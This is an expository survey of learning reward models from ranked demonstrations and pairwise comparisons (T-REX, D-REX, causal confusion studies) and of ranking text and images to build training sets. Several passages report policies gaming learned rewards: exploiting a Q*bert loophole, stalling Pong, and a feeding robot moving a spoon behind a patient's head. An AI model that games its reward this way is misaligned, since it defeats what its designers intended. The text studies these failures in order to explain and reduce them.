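A policy that imitates poor runs will usually perform poorly too. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from someone's behaviour, has the same weakness because it normally fits a reward under which the demonstrator seems nearly perfect. T-REX instead fits a reward that explains why some runs rank above others.

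The reward model assigns a reward $r(s)$ to each state $s$, such as a few frames of a game. A run's score $R(\tau)$ is the sum of the rewards of its states. When run $\tau_j$ ranks above run $\tau_i$, the loss is $-\log \sigma\big(R(\tau_j) - R(\tau_i)\big)$. This is the Bradley-Terry loss used in RLHF, with runs in place of answers.

Suppose three runs by a walking robot cover 1, 2 and 3 metres, and people rank the longer runs higher. Distance is the only feature, so a run's score is $w$ times its distance, and training sets $w$. Added up over the three pairs, the loss is 2.08 at $w = 0$, 0.75 at $w = 1$ and 4.75 at $w = -1$, so training makes $w$ positive. A 10-metre run then scores more than three times as much as the best demonstration, and reinforcement learning will search for a policy that produces one. A policy that imitated all three runs would cover about 2 metres, and one that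 imitated only the best would cover about 3.

The ranking does not prove that going further than 3 metres is better. A reward of $-(\text{distance} - 3)^2$ gives the runs −4, −1 and 0, which preserves their order, but the best demonstration already earns the highest possible reward. The first reward keeps increasing beyond 3 metres only because it is linear. T-REX uses a neural network, which may or may not continue the trend, so its extrapolation has to be tested.

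A neural network needs more data than a short ranking provides. Twelve runs make only 66 pairs, so T-REX cuts the runs into short clips and assumes that a clip from a better run is better than a clip from a worse one. This produces thousands of training pairs but mislabels some, since a bad run can have good moments. On most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues also required the clip from the better run to start no earlier than the other clip. That worked better than choosing clips freely, probably because later clips tend to show more progress. With this rule, however, anything that changes steadily during a game will help to predict rank, whether or not it matters to the player.

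### The 2019 results

The demonstrations came from partly trained reinforcement-learning agents saved at different stages. For the main tests, Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by their true scores. They hid the on-screen score and number of lives from the reward model so that it could not rely on them.

In simulated running tasks, T-REX went much farther than the best demonstration in the weakest set for two robots. It covered 46.9 units of distance against 12.5 with the two-legged HalfCheetah, and 15.1 against 3.7 with the one-legged Hopper, where an agent trained on the true reward covered 15.9. T-REX did badly with the four-legged Ant, covering 7.3 units when the best of the stronger demonstrations covered 54.6.

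The Atari experiments used twelve demonstrations per game. Brown and colleagues then repeated the experiments with rankings from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small online tasks. Six workers judged each pair of videos, and the most common answer became the label.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking | Accuracy of workers' labels |
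|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games with true rankings and in five with the workers' rankings. These results are the best of three training runs, so a single run would often do worse.

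The largest score, on Q*bert, is the weakest evidence for the method, because the learned reward matched the true score poorly. The policy did well by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. The reward learned for Pong came to favour long games without a clear winner.

T-REX was also tested on recordings of novice human players, again ranked by true score. It beat the best human demonstration in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man. Like Hero, those two games require a player to find a way through a maze while balancing several goals.

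T-REX's main practical advantage was that it needed few comparisons. The Atari rankings required at most 66 per game, all made in advance. An earlier method that combined demonstrations with comparisons collected during training used 3,400. T-REX scored higher than that method in three of the seven games that both had played, even though T-REX's demonstrations were far worse.

### Errors in the ranking

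Brown and colleagues tested how many ranking errors T-REX could tolerate by repeatedly swapping neighbouring runs in the Hopper ranking. Performance held up until about 15% of pairs were in the wrong order. This is a mild test, because neighbouring runs are often similar in quality and the worst run rarely ends up near the top.

The Mechanical Turk labels had more errors, but their accuracy did not reliably predict whether the method would work. It worked on Beam Rider with 63% of labels correct and failed on Pong with 80%. It had already failed on Hero with a perfect ranking, so better labels would not have helped there. Enduro is the one clear case where the labels seem to have caused the failure.

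Brown and colleagues also tried ranking the robot runs by when the agent produced them, assuming that later runs were better. The results were comparable to those with true rankings at most stages, which suggests that a rough order is often enough.

### D-REX: making the ranking without people

If a rough order is enough, a computer may be able to supply it. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, did this with disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX):

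1. Train a policy to imitate the unranked demonstrations.
2. Run that policy with different amounts of noise. At noise level $\epsilon$, it takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and its usual action otherwise.
3. Rank the runs by noise level, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Apply T-REX to this ranking.

On Atari, the method used ten demonstrations to generate 100 ranked runs, twenty at each of five noise levels from 2% to 100%. On the robot tasks, it needed only one demonstration.

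D-REX assumes that the imitating policy is clearly better than random and that more noise makes it worse. Brown and colleagues checked this on two robot tasks and seven Atari games, and average performance fell almost steadily as they added noise. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that the assumption may fail in more complex domains. Even where it holds, the ranking covers only the range between random behaviour and the imitating policy, so the learned reward has to extrapolate beyond that range to behaviour better than the demonstrator's.

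D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. Its score was 77% higher on Hopper and 418% higher on HalfCheetah, again taking the best of three training runs. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. In Q*bert, it found a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. Training with a reward of one point per step survived did worse than D-REX in every Atari game except Pong, so in most games the learned reward was more than a bonus for staying alive.

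The D-REX paper also gives a condition under which a policy is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator. Let $J$ be the expected total of true reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The guarantee holds if

$$J(\text{best policy}) - J(\text{demonstrations}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is how much room the demonstrator leaves for improvement. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the trained policy's behaviour is from that of the best policy, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that error is multiplied by 200. A reward that is accurate on every demonstration can therefore still fail the condition if it is badly wrong at one state that no demonstration visits.

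### Crowd workers and recorded clips

T-REX and D-REX train the new policy by trial and error in a simulator. Trial and error in the real world is often too slow or dangerous, so offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely on recorded data. That data must still be labelled with rewards, which people can supply by comparing clips.

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected such comparisons from about 100 paid workers with no experience in robotics or reinforcement learning research. The clips came from existing datasets covering robot control, Atari games and simulated driving. They trained a reward model on the comparisons, used it to label the whole dataset with rewards, and then trained a policy on the labelled data.

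To improve the workers' labels, Yuan and colleagues showed them five examples with detailed explanations and discarded labels that scored too low against a small set checked by experts. In a left-turn driving task, both steps improved accuracy, and the final labels agreed with the experts' 98% of the time. The experts in this task were the researchers, so the figure measures agreement with one interpretation of the task.

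Yuan and colleagues compared the workers' labels with synthetic ones, which a program generated from the task's hand-written reward. The synthetic labels should have an advantage, because the same reward also measures the final policy. On the robot tasks, the result depended on the type of reward model. The published averages give nine comparisons, covering three groups of tasks and three training algorithms. Synthetic labels did better in eight of them when the reward model was a simple neural network, but the workers' labels did better in six when it was a transformer, which can take account of a whole clip. Many of the differences are small.

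On Atari, the workers' labels led to higher scores than synthetic labels in all five games, but the difference was small except in Breakout and Q*bert. In Breakout, the policy scored 33.5 with the workers' labels, 3.0 with synthetic labels and 79.9 with the true reward. In driving, the average success rate was 71% with the workers' labels, 63% with synthetic labels and 70% with a carefully designed reward. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people judge a clip as a whole and notice details that a simple reward misses. This would explain the driving results well, since good driving is hard to reduce to a formula.

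### Features that merely accompany rank

The most serious problem with learning from a ranking is that many things can change along with quality. Suppose the robot in the earlier example also leans forward by 5, 10 and 15 degrees in the three runs. A reward for leaning then fits the ranking as well as a reward for distance does. The two rewards differ only in how they rank runs that nobody recorded, such as one where the robot leans so far that it falls over.

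Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that this happens even with plenty of data. They made runs of varying quality by adding noise to an expert policy, much as D-REX adds noise to a policy trained by imitation. They used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

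| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, almost every recorded run brought the spoon toward the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of a smaller distance. Both decrease as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head, so the robot earned more reward by moving it there than by feeding the patient. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with reward, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

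Testing the reward model on new pairs did not reveal the problem, because those pairs came from the same kind of runs as the training data. The learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one in all three tasks, so better reinforcement learning would not have helped. This is another case of overoptimization, and T-REX is especially prone to it because it has no KL penalty to keep the policy close to the demonstrations.

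Noise in the comparisons made the problem worse. Accuracy on new pairs stayed high, but the policies performed much worse. The earlier calculation, in which random errors left the order of two answers intact, applies only to items like those in the training data, not to new states, where the result depends on which features the reward model has learned. Missing information was just as harmful. When Tien and colleagues hid a feature that the reward in the feeding task depended on, success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

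In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) prove that on some datasets a reward fitted to a ranking keeps a fixed error, while their own method recovers almost exactly the right set of rewards. A ranking also gives no information about two demonstrators who are equally good overall but skilled at different tasks. Their method avoids both problems, but someone has to state in advance how far each demonstrator might fall short of the best possible behaviour, and this is harder than judging which of two runs is better.

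### Attempts to fix the problem

The simplest remedy is to remove features that should not affect the reward. Tien and colleagues found that this greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It did not help with the feeding task, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs.

Choosing comparisons more carefully may help when people don't know which features are misleading. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built simple grid-world tasks to test this. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal, and the water settles when the agent stops. In successful runs the water is calm at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward standing still.

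Chen and colleagues' method picks the demonstration whose rank would be most informative for the reward model, asks a person to compare it with demonstrations already ranked, and inserts it into the order. It had the highest average score in five of the six tasks. In a task with lava to avoid, it averaged 17.7 against 8.7 for standard preference learning, mainly because it learned the wrong goal in fewer training runs. They had only five training runs per task and consider the statistical evidence fairly weak. The method may also be sensitive to ranking mistakes, since each demonstration's position determines its label against every other demonstration in the order.

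Another option is to keep the policy out of states where nobody has tested the reward. When Tien and colleagues added a penalty for leaving the training data, the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well, and performance got worse. Offline reinforcement learning applies this idea more strictly, because the policy never explores and many algorithms keep it close to the recorded actions. This should reduce the damage from a misleading reward but also limits how far the policy can improve on its data.

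In *TROFI*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) combined T-REX with an offline algorithm that includes a term for imitating the recorded actions. On twelve robot datasets, their published scores average about 80 when only 5% of runs are ranked, compared with 83 for the true reward and 49 for plain imitation. Their headline result puts TROFI slightly ahead of the true reward, but it uses whichever of four ranking percentages worked best on each dataset. The rankings came from true scores, so the study shows how few rankings the method needs but not how well it works when people make mistakes in ranking.

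### Where the method stands now

Researchers now use T-REX mostly as a component of larger systems or as a baseline for newer methods. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies it to ranked runs of language-model agents, then uses offline reinforcement learning. *SPLASH!* (2025) takes D-REX as its main inspiration and benchmark, and notes that T-REX performs poorly on long games such as Montezuma's Revenge.

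*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses ranked runs to train a general reward model for robots. The training data contains more than a million runs from 21 types of robot, including many failures. The model learns to predict how far a task has progressed, whether it has succeeded and which of two runs did it better. Comparisons are useful because it is hard to say how much progress a failed run made, but easy to say that a successful run was better.

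Several parts of the design make misleading features less useful. Both runs in a comparison have the same number of frames, so the model cannot judge quality by length. In some pairs, one run carries out a different instruction, and the model has to mark it as making no progress however skilful it looks. Other pairs compare a successful run with a copy that partly plays backwards, which teaches the model that undoing progress is bad.

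In tests on real robots, policies trained with Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best competing method. Liang and colleagues collected no new human comparisons. They ordered each pair using existing records of which run succeeded or got further, the instruction, or the edit to the video.

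## Ranking existing texts and images to build a training set

Unlike a record of a robot's run, which shows how far the robot got, web pages and photographs have no built-in measure of success, so a developer who wants to keep the best ones has to define "better" and find a judge. There are also too many to compare directly, since a language model may learn from hundreds of millions of documents. Developers usually have the judge compare a small sample of pairs, train a scoring model on the answers, and use it to rate everything else.

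### From pairs of documents to a scored corpus

Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, did this for the web text used in pretraining. Their judge was a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, and people only checked a small part of its work. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw two documents and cut each to an excerpt of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. Ask the judge which excerpt has more of a stated quality. Ask several times and in both orders, because language models tend to favour a text for its position, then average the answers into a confidence $p$ that B beats A.
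3. Fit a Bradley-Terry scorer to 250,000 such pairs for each quality.
4. Score every document in a corpus of 260 billion tokens.
5. Draw 30 billion tokens of documents, favouring high scores, and train a new model on them from scratch.

The four qualities were writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. Each has its own score $s$, and the loss for a pair is

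$$-p \log \sigma(s_B - s_A) - (1-p)\log \sigma(s_A - s_B).$$

This is the reward-model loss from RLHF, except that there is no prompt and the label can be a degree of confidence instead of a plain choice. If the judge is 80% sure that B is better, the loss is lowest when B's score is about 1.39 points higher than A's.

The scorer, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, agreed with GPT-3.5-turbo on over 93% of new pairs. Scoring the whole corpus took 520 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, more than twice as much as one of the training runs that followed, but a developer only has to do it once and can reuse the scores.

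### Why sampling can beat keeping only the best

The obvious way to use the scores is to keep the highest-rated documents. Wettig and colleagues instead drew documents at random, with the probability of drawing document $d_i$ given by

$$p(d_i) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{s_i}{\tau}\right).$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the score matters. Near zero, the rule keeps only the top documents, and at very high values it ignores the scores. The same exponential appears in the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, with $\beta$ in place of $\tau$. With large samples, the method approximates pretraining on a random subset and then using RLHF to steer the model toward highly rated documents. A low temperature therefore acts like a weak KL penalty.

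By a rough calculation, sampling gives up most of the possible gain in score but keeps the selection almost as varied as the corpus. Wettig and colleagues rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1. If the scores also follow a bell curve, keeping the best 30 billion of 260 billion tokens (the top 11.5%) selects documents whose mean score is 1.7 above the corpus average and whose lowest score is 1.2 above it. Sampling with $\tau = 2$ raises the average by just under 0.5, and about a third of the chosen documents still score below the corpus average.

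The experiments measured perplexity and a task score. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text from the corpus, so lower is better. The task score is an average over ten tests of reading comprehension, common sense and world knowledge.

| Criterion | Perplexity, top documents only | Perplexity, sampled at τ = 2 | Task score, top documents only | Task score, sampled at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
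| Writing style | 10.53 | 8.90 | 43.4 | 45.0 |
| Facts and trivia | 10.56 | 8.91 | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Educational value | 10.59 | 8.91 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Required expertise | 11.54 | 8.93 | 43.9 | 46.0 |

Random selection gave a perplexity of 8.96 and a task score of 44.9. Keeping only the top documents made perplexity much worse on every criterion, while sampling improved it slightly. Task scores favored sampling less clearly. For educational value, the two methods tied on average, but only sampling beat random selection on all ten tasks.

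The danger is clearest when texts are ranked by the expertise they require. Keeping only the most demanding texts lowered the common-sense score from 55.0 to 48.7, presumably because specialist writing contains little about everyday life. Sampling instead gave a score of 55.5.

Sampling should also limit the harm from a faulty scorer. Wettig and colleagues found that some documents rated highly for educational value were about schools and universities but taught nothing. If a scorer overrates a kind of page, keeping the top documents fills the dataset with it, whereas sampling only makes it more common.

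Educational value was the most useful criterion. The model trained on text selected this way did about as well as a model that scored 46.8 after training on 50% more randomly chosen text. Selecting for writing style gave the lowest perplexity but almost no gain on the tasks, so a text can be well written without being especially useful for training.

Very small differences in these scores deserve little weight. Wettig and colleagues also trained models on the same documents, ordered by how much expertise they require. Training from easy to hard raised the task score by 0.6, and the reverse order raised it by 0.5. Opposite orders are unlikely to help for the same reason, so some of that gain may be chance.

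### How far people checked the judge

For each criterion, Wettig and colleagues picked two sets of 40 documents that clearly differed in quality, which made 1,600 easy pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo agreed with their ranking on over 97% of the pairs for three criteria and on 92% for facts and trivia.

In a harder test, they ranked ten documents by writing style and asked the model to do the same. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The model scored 0.79 when it compared pairs, putting about 40 of the 45 pairs in the researchers' order, but only 0.61 when it graded each document from 1 to 10. This supports asking for comparisons instead of grades, though the test used only ten documents, one criterion and the researchers' own taste.

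The training results therefore show that GPT-3.5-turbo's comparisons are useful. These results apply to human comparisons only to the extent that people would have given the same answers. Wettig and colleagues say that a large collection of human judgements is still needed to find out whether they would.

The judge also had systematic biases. It favoured Wikipedia articles in English, although it was instructed to ignore language. To look for social biases, Wettig and colleagues sampled a tenth of a collection of web pages labelled with their owners' roles. Sampling by required expertise kept 22% of the pages by postdoctoral fellows but only 6% of those by quilters. Keeping only the top-ranked pages, instead of sampling, made such gaps far larger.

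### Edu-QuRating: several scores for an educational corpus

Educational value did best in *QuRating*, but it is a broad label covering qualities that can vary separately, such as accuracy, engagement and organisation. *Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) splits it into six criteria: the level of education a text assumes, its suitability for primary pupils, suitability for secondary pupils, factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. It also defines another 14 for materials that teach children to read.

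The judge was again a language model, GPT-4.1-mini. Garrod and colleagues read the probabilities it gave to the answers "A" and "B" instead of asking it the same question many times, which cut the number of calls by a factor of 20. They also tested how many comparisons a scorer needs. Its error on new pairs fell steadily up to 200,000 training pairs and hardly changed between 200,000 and 400,000. The final scorer picked the same text as the judge in 91.7% of new pairs.

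They scored 322 million documents that an earlier filter had selected as educational. They kept only documents that scored above the median for all three of accuracy, engagement and structure, whereas Wettig and colleagues had sampled by score. 16% of the documents passed. If the three scores were unrelated, 12.5% would have passed, so the criteria overlap but are far from identical.

To test the selection, they trained models with 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens. Mathematics and code made up 30% of the data in every run, and only the other 70% changed.

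| Text in the other 70% | Average accuracy on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Existing educational dataset (FineWeb-Edu) | 38.1% |
| Above the median on all three criteria | 39.0% |
| Stricter on structure, looser on accuracy and engagement | 39.6% |
| Half the stricter selection, half general web text | 39.6% |

Garrod and colleagues made the stricter selection by accident when they set the thresholds wrongly in one run, and they reported it as a separate condition. Replacing half of that selection with general web text left the average unchanged and gave the best score on general tasks, which again suggests that variety matters as well as quality.

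The gains are small and uneven. Most were on tests of school science and everyday reasoning, while scores on two broad tests of academic knowledge barely changed. Each result comes from a single training run, and the published error bars reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. A different random start could change the order of the results.

The scores received less human checking than those in *QuRating*. Garrod and colleagues compared them with existing labels on about 15,800 teaching materials. The scores for assumed level and primary suitability each had a correlation of over 0.6 with the labelled level of education. This is a reasonable check on difficulty, but it does not show whether the accuracy score reflects how accurate the material is. They left assessment by educators to later work.

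Garrod and colleagues then used the same kind of scorer as a reward for reinforcement learning. They trained a small chat model to answer requests from teachers, and a different language model compared its answers with those of the original. The trained model won 78% of comparisons on teaching quality but only 41% on following instructions. Adding a reward for matching the length, format and instruction-following of a good reference answer changed these figures to 81% and 68%. The result without the added reward looks like overoptimization, though they note that they did not establish the cause. When they used the scores to filter data instead, average performance on general tasks also rose. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but we would expect this contrast if imitating filtered data puts less optimization pressure on a faulty score than reinforcement learning does.

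### Photographs in a preference dataset

People have done much more of the judging for images than for text. Most preference datasets for image generators contain only generated images, or add only poor photographs. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) argue in *HPSv3* that such datasets have no good upper limit on quality because they contain no examples of excellent images. They added 57,759 high-quality photographs to a new dataset, HPDv3.

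Ma and colleagues started with about 5 million images from the internet. A model trained on 20,000 human ratings scored each image for its appearance, and they kept the best in each of 12 categories. Choosing within categories matters because product photographs, for example, tend to score lower than landscapes. Another model wrote a caption for each photograph, and image generators used the caption to produce new images with the same proportions as the original. An annotator could therefore compare a photograph with a generated image of the same scene.

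Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair. To qualify, they had to match the consensus of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs for which confidence in the annotators' choice exceeded 95%. This filter removes many labelling mistakes, but it also removes pairs on which people reasonably differ.

The resulting scorer, HPSv3, does not give an image one fixed score. It predicts an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, then averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the possible scores:

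$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(r_1 - r_2)\big], \qquad r_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \sigma_i).$$

The $\sigma_i$ outside the brackets is the spread, and the $\sigma$ inside them is the logistic function. A wide spread moves the prediction toward 50%, so the scorer can represent uncertainty about a pair without giving both images the same average.

HPSv3 predicted people's choices on HPDv3's test pairs 76.9% of the time, compared with 65.6% for the best older scorer. Part of this lead must come from training on the same kind of pairs. The lead was much smaller on older test sets, and a competitor was slightly ahead on one. HPSv3's treatment of uncertainty added only 0.6 points on HPDv3, so the data and the larger underlying model probably account for most of the improvement.

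### Photographs and damaged copies

HPDv3 still needs people to compare each photograph with other images. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, removed this step by assuming that a good photograph is better than a damaged copy. D-REX similarly ranked robot runs by how much noise it had added, assuming that runs with less noise were better.

Their first objection to comparing generated images is that the images are often poor. In Pick-a-Pic, a widely used dataset of users' choices, even the preferred image often has distorted details or unnatural colours. A label records only that the other image was worse, so it provides little information about what a good image would look like. Scorers trained on such choices have the same problem, and Chen and colleagues found that optimizing for their scores can push a generator toward a uniform style and away from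 fine detail.

They built their own pairs from 25,096 professional photographs in HPDv3:

1. Keep the photographs that are more colourful than average. This left 10,475.
2. Use software to find the most noticeable part of each photograph, and have an old image generator repaint that part from the caption. The result usually has visible flaws in an otherwise identical scene.
3. Discard pairs in which the damage is negligible. This left 4,041.
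4. Keep the 512 pairs whose original photographs score highest.

PickScore, an automatic scorer, replaced annotators in the last two steps. A pair was kept only if the photograph scored at least 0.02 higher than its copy, and PickScore scores also determined the final 512. The whole process took about 52 hours on one graphics card.

The generators were two versions of Stable Diffusion, which produces an image by gradually removing noise. The first training stage taught each generator to give photographs a higher likelihood than its own images, and the second applied a form of DPO to the 512 pairs. The baseline used the same form of DPO on 851,000 human comparisons from Pick-a-Pic.

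| Generator and training | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA (image quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, no further training | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| DPO on 851,000 human comparisons | 21.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| 512 photographs and damaged copies | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, no further training | 22.42 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| DPO on 851,000 human comparisons | 22.70 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
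| 512 photographs and damaged copies | 22.80 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

These results are impressive for 512 pairs, but two of the three measures are not fully independent of the method. PickScore was used to help choose the training data. HPSv3 was trained partly on comparisons between generated images and photographs from the same collection, so it should give higher scores to a generator whose images have become more like those photographs.

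A human study gives some support. Eighteen participants compared images for 60 prompts, and on most prompts the majority preferred the new version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 to the original, and likewise to the DPO version. It did well even on non-photographic styles. For anime, it beat the original on 11 of 15 prompts and the DPO version on 9 of 15, though a margin of 9 to 6 could easily be luck.

The pairs seem to have contributed less than the photographs. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the first stage alone raised the HPSv3 score from 5.98 to 6.83, while the second stage alone raised it only to 6.11. Chen and colleagues think the photographs were too far from what the generator could produce, so its output had to become more like them before the pairs could help.

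The method also depends on human comparisons more than it first appears to. PickScore was trained on people's choices between generated images, the labels that Chen and colleagues find insufficient. The filtering is not essential, though. Without any of it, the generator still scored 6.91 on HPSv3, above the DPO baseline, and 20.88 on PickScore, below the baseline.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the procedure with popular AI-generated images from Civitai, a website where users share them. The resulting model beat the one trained on photographs on all six automatic measures, with an HPSv3 score of 8.67. The measures may simply give that style higher scores, and the study with people did not include this model. Still, the result suggests that the reference images need to be good examples but don't have to be photographs.

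### Votes instead of annotators

On Civitai, ordinary users had already ranked images by reacting to the ones they liked. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) uses Reddit votes in the same way. It contains 385,563 pairs of answers from 18 forums, on topics from cooking to legal advice.

Raw vote counts would mislead because an older answer has had more time to collect votes. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that SHP uses posting times to avoid favouring older posts. SHP counts an answer as preferred only if it was written later than the other and still has a higher score. Suppose one answer appears at nine o'clock and reaches 40 points. If another appears at noon and reaches 60, SHP records a preference for the second. If the second reaches only 20, SHP leaves the pair out because the first had a three-hour head start.

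This rule removes one bias but may create another, because the preferred answer in every pair is the later one. Anything that distinguishes late answers from early ones will help a reward model predict the label. Late answers might respond to earlier ones or correct them. T-REX had a similar weakness when it took the better clip from later in a game.

Votes also reflect who happened to read the thread and what they enjoyed, so a joke or a popular mistake can outscore a correct answer. OpenAssistant, the other large dataset of human-written answers, avoids some of this because its volunteers rated answers deliberately. But the volunteers also wrote the answers, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes, so both the text and the ratings reflect the kind of person who volunteers.

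A developer can use votes without discarding the less popular answers. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) ranks the answers to each question by preference scores derived from votes, then reweights them. Its SHP training pool has 17,096 answers to 3,786 questions, all from a forum for simple explanations. Filters remove some answers because of their length or formatting, but none because of a low score.

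Training on SHP can also make a model worse. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared several sources of human preferences at different budgets. Models trained on HelpSteer3, in which instructed annotators compared an assistant's answers, improved steadily as the budget grew. Models trained on SHP levelled off or declined, and in every model family they fell below the untrained baseline. Anthropic's comparisons gave results between the two, even though the test questions came from the same source as those comparisons.

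The vote-based labels are only one possible cause. Models trained on SHP also varied most in the length of their answers. In addition, SHP's answers are forum comments, while the test rewarded answers that sound like an assistant. Better labels would not fix that mismatch, because even a perfect ranking can only select the best forum comments, and a model that imitates them will still write like a forum user.

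## Do people know which training data is good?

The models that learned from Reddit answers illustrate a wider objection to ranking training data, which is that a model can learn much more from an example that looks bad than from one that looks excellent. If people judge examples by how good they look, they may rank them accurately by that standard and still end up with a worse model.

What a developer wants to know is an example's training value, the change in the model's performance when the example joins the dataset. For an example $z$ and a dataset $D$, it is

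$$V(z \mid D) = J(D \cup \{z\}) - J(D),$$

where $J(D)$ is the test performance of a model trained on $D$. An annotator usually sees only $z$, but the value also depends on the rest of the data, the model and the tests. A tenth clear explanation of photosynthesis adds little to a dataset that already has nine, whereas a clumsy page about a rare plant disease may be the only one on its subject.

### Sixteen researchers and 499 web pages

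*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) tested whether people can recognise useful pretraining text. In this benchmark, the training recipe stays fixed and only the data changes, so a difference between two models should come from their data.

For a study in the appendix, 16 AI graduate students and professors volunteered to label 499 web documents, randomly sampled from text that had been through rule-based filtering and deduplication but not quality filtering. Three people labelled each document as good or bad for training a language model, and the majority decided the label. The instructions encouraged them to look through the tests the model would be given, to consider whether the text would help with requests such as writing a letter or cooking a dish, and to watch for harmful content. The examples of bad documents were a page of phone numbers for a church prayer line and an advertisement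 for a radio show, and the examples of good ones were a noodle recipe and an awkwardly written article about travel books.

All three annotators agreed on 281 documents, or 56%. On average, pairs of annotators agreed 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Since 499 documents are far too few to train a language model, Li and colleagues used the labels to evaluate automatic filters. They measured each filter's ROC-AUC, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen document that people called good than to a randomly chosen one they called bad. Guessing would get 50%, and a perfect filter would get 100%.

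They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the text each filter kept, roughly the top 15%. The main result was the model's CORE score, an average over 22 tests, scaled so that 0% is random guessing and 100% is every answer right.

The filter that matched the human labels most closely was AskLLM, which asks a language model whether a document would be helpful. Its ROC-AUC was about 82%, but the model trained on the data it selected scored only about 28.5%. Several filters built with fastText, a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, led to scores above 31%. The fastText filters that led to the best and worst scores both had an ROC-AUC of about 73%, so agreement with the human labels didn't predict which of the two would work better.

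Results on individual tests were similar. Filters that agreed more with people did somewhat better on StrategyQA, which tests multi-step reasoning, and somewhat worse on SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension. In both cases agreement accounted for less than 30% of the variation in scores, and most other tests showed no relationship. Li and colleagues suggest that human curators may choose too narrow a range of text, but they did not test this.

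The annotators were AI researchers who had the list of tests, so they should have been better at this than most people. Still, the study is weaker evidence against human ranking than it first appears. Nobody trained a model on documents that people had chosen, and the annotators labeled each document on its own instead of comparing documents. The study also covered only a handful of filters, all for web text used in pretraining.

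ROC-AUC is also an awkward measure here because it covers the whole ranking, while a filter's effect depends on which documents it ranks at the top. If half the documents in a pool are good and a filter keeps the top 15%, it discards both documents in about 70% of the good–bad pairs that ROC-AUC is based on. Two filters can therefore have the same ROC-AUC and select quite different text.

In the main comparison of filters, AskLLM raised the CORE score from 27.5% to 28.6%, while the best fastText filter raised it to 30.2%. Other evidence also suggests that human preferences can improve on random selection. In *CritiQ* (2025), language-model agents work out written quality criteria from only about 30 pairs that people have compared, and a scorer based on those criteria selects text about code, mathematics and logic. Llama 3.1 models that continued training on the selected text did better than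 models that trained on a uniform sample. In QuRating, using a language model's comparisons to select training text also worked better than random selection. These results are compatible with DataComp-LM, where judgements close to people's did better than no quality filter but worse than a filter that didn't use them.

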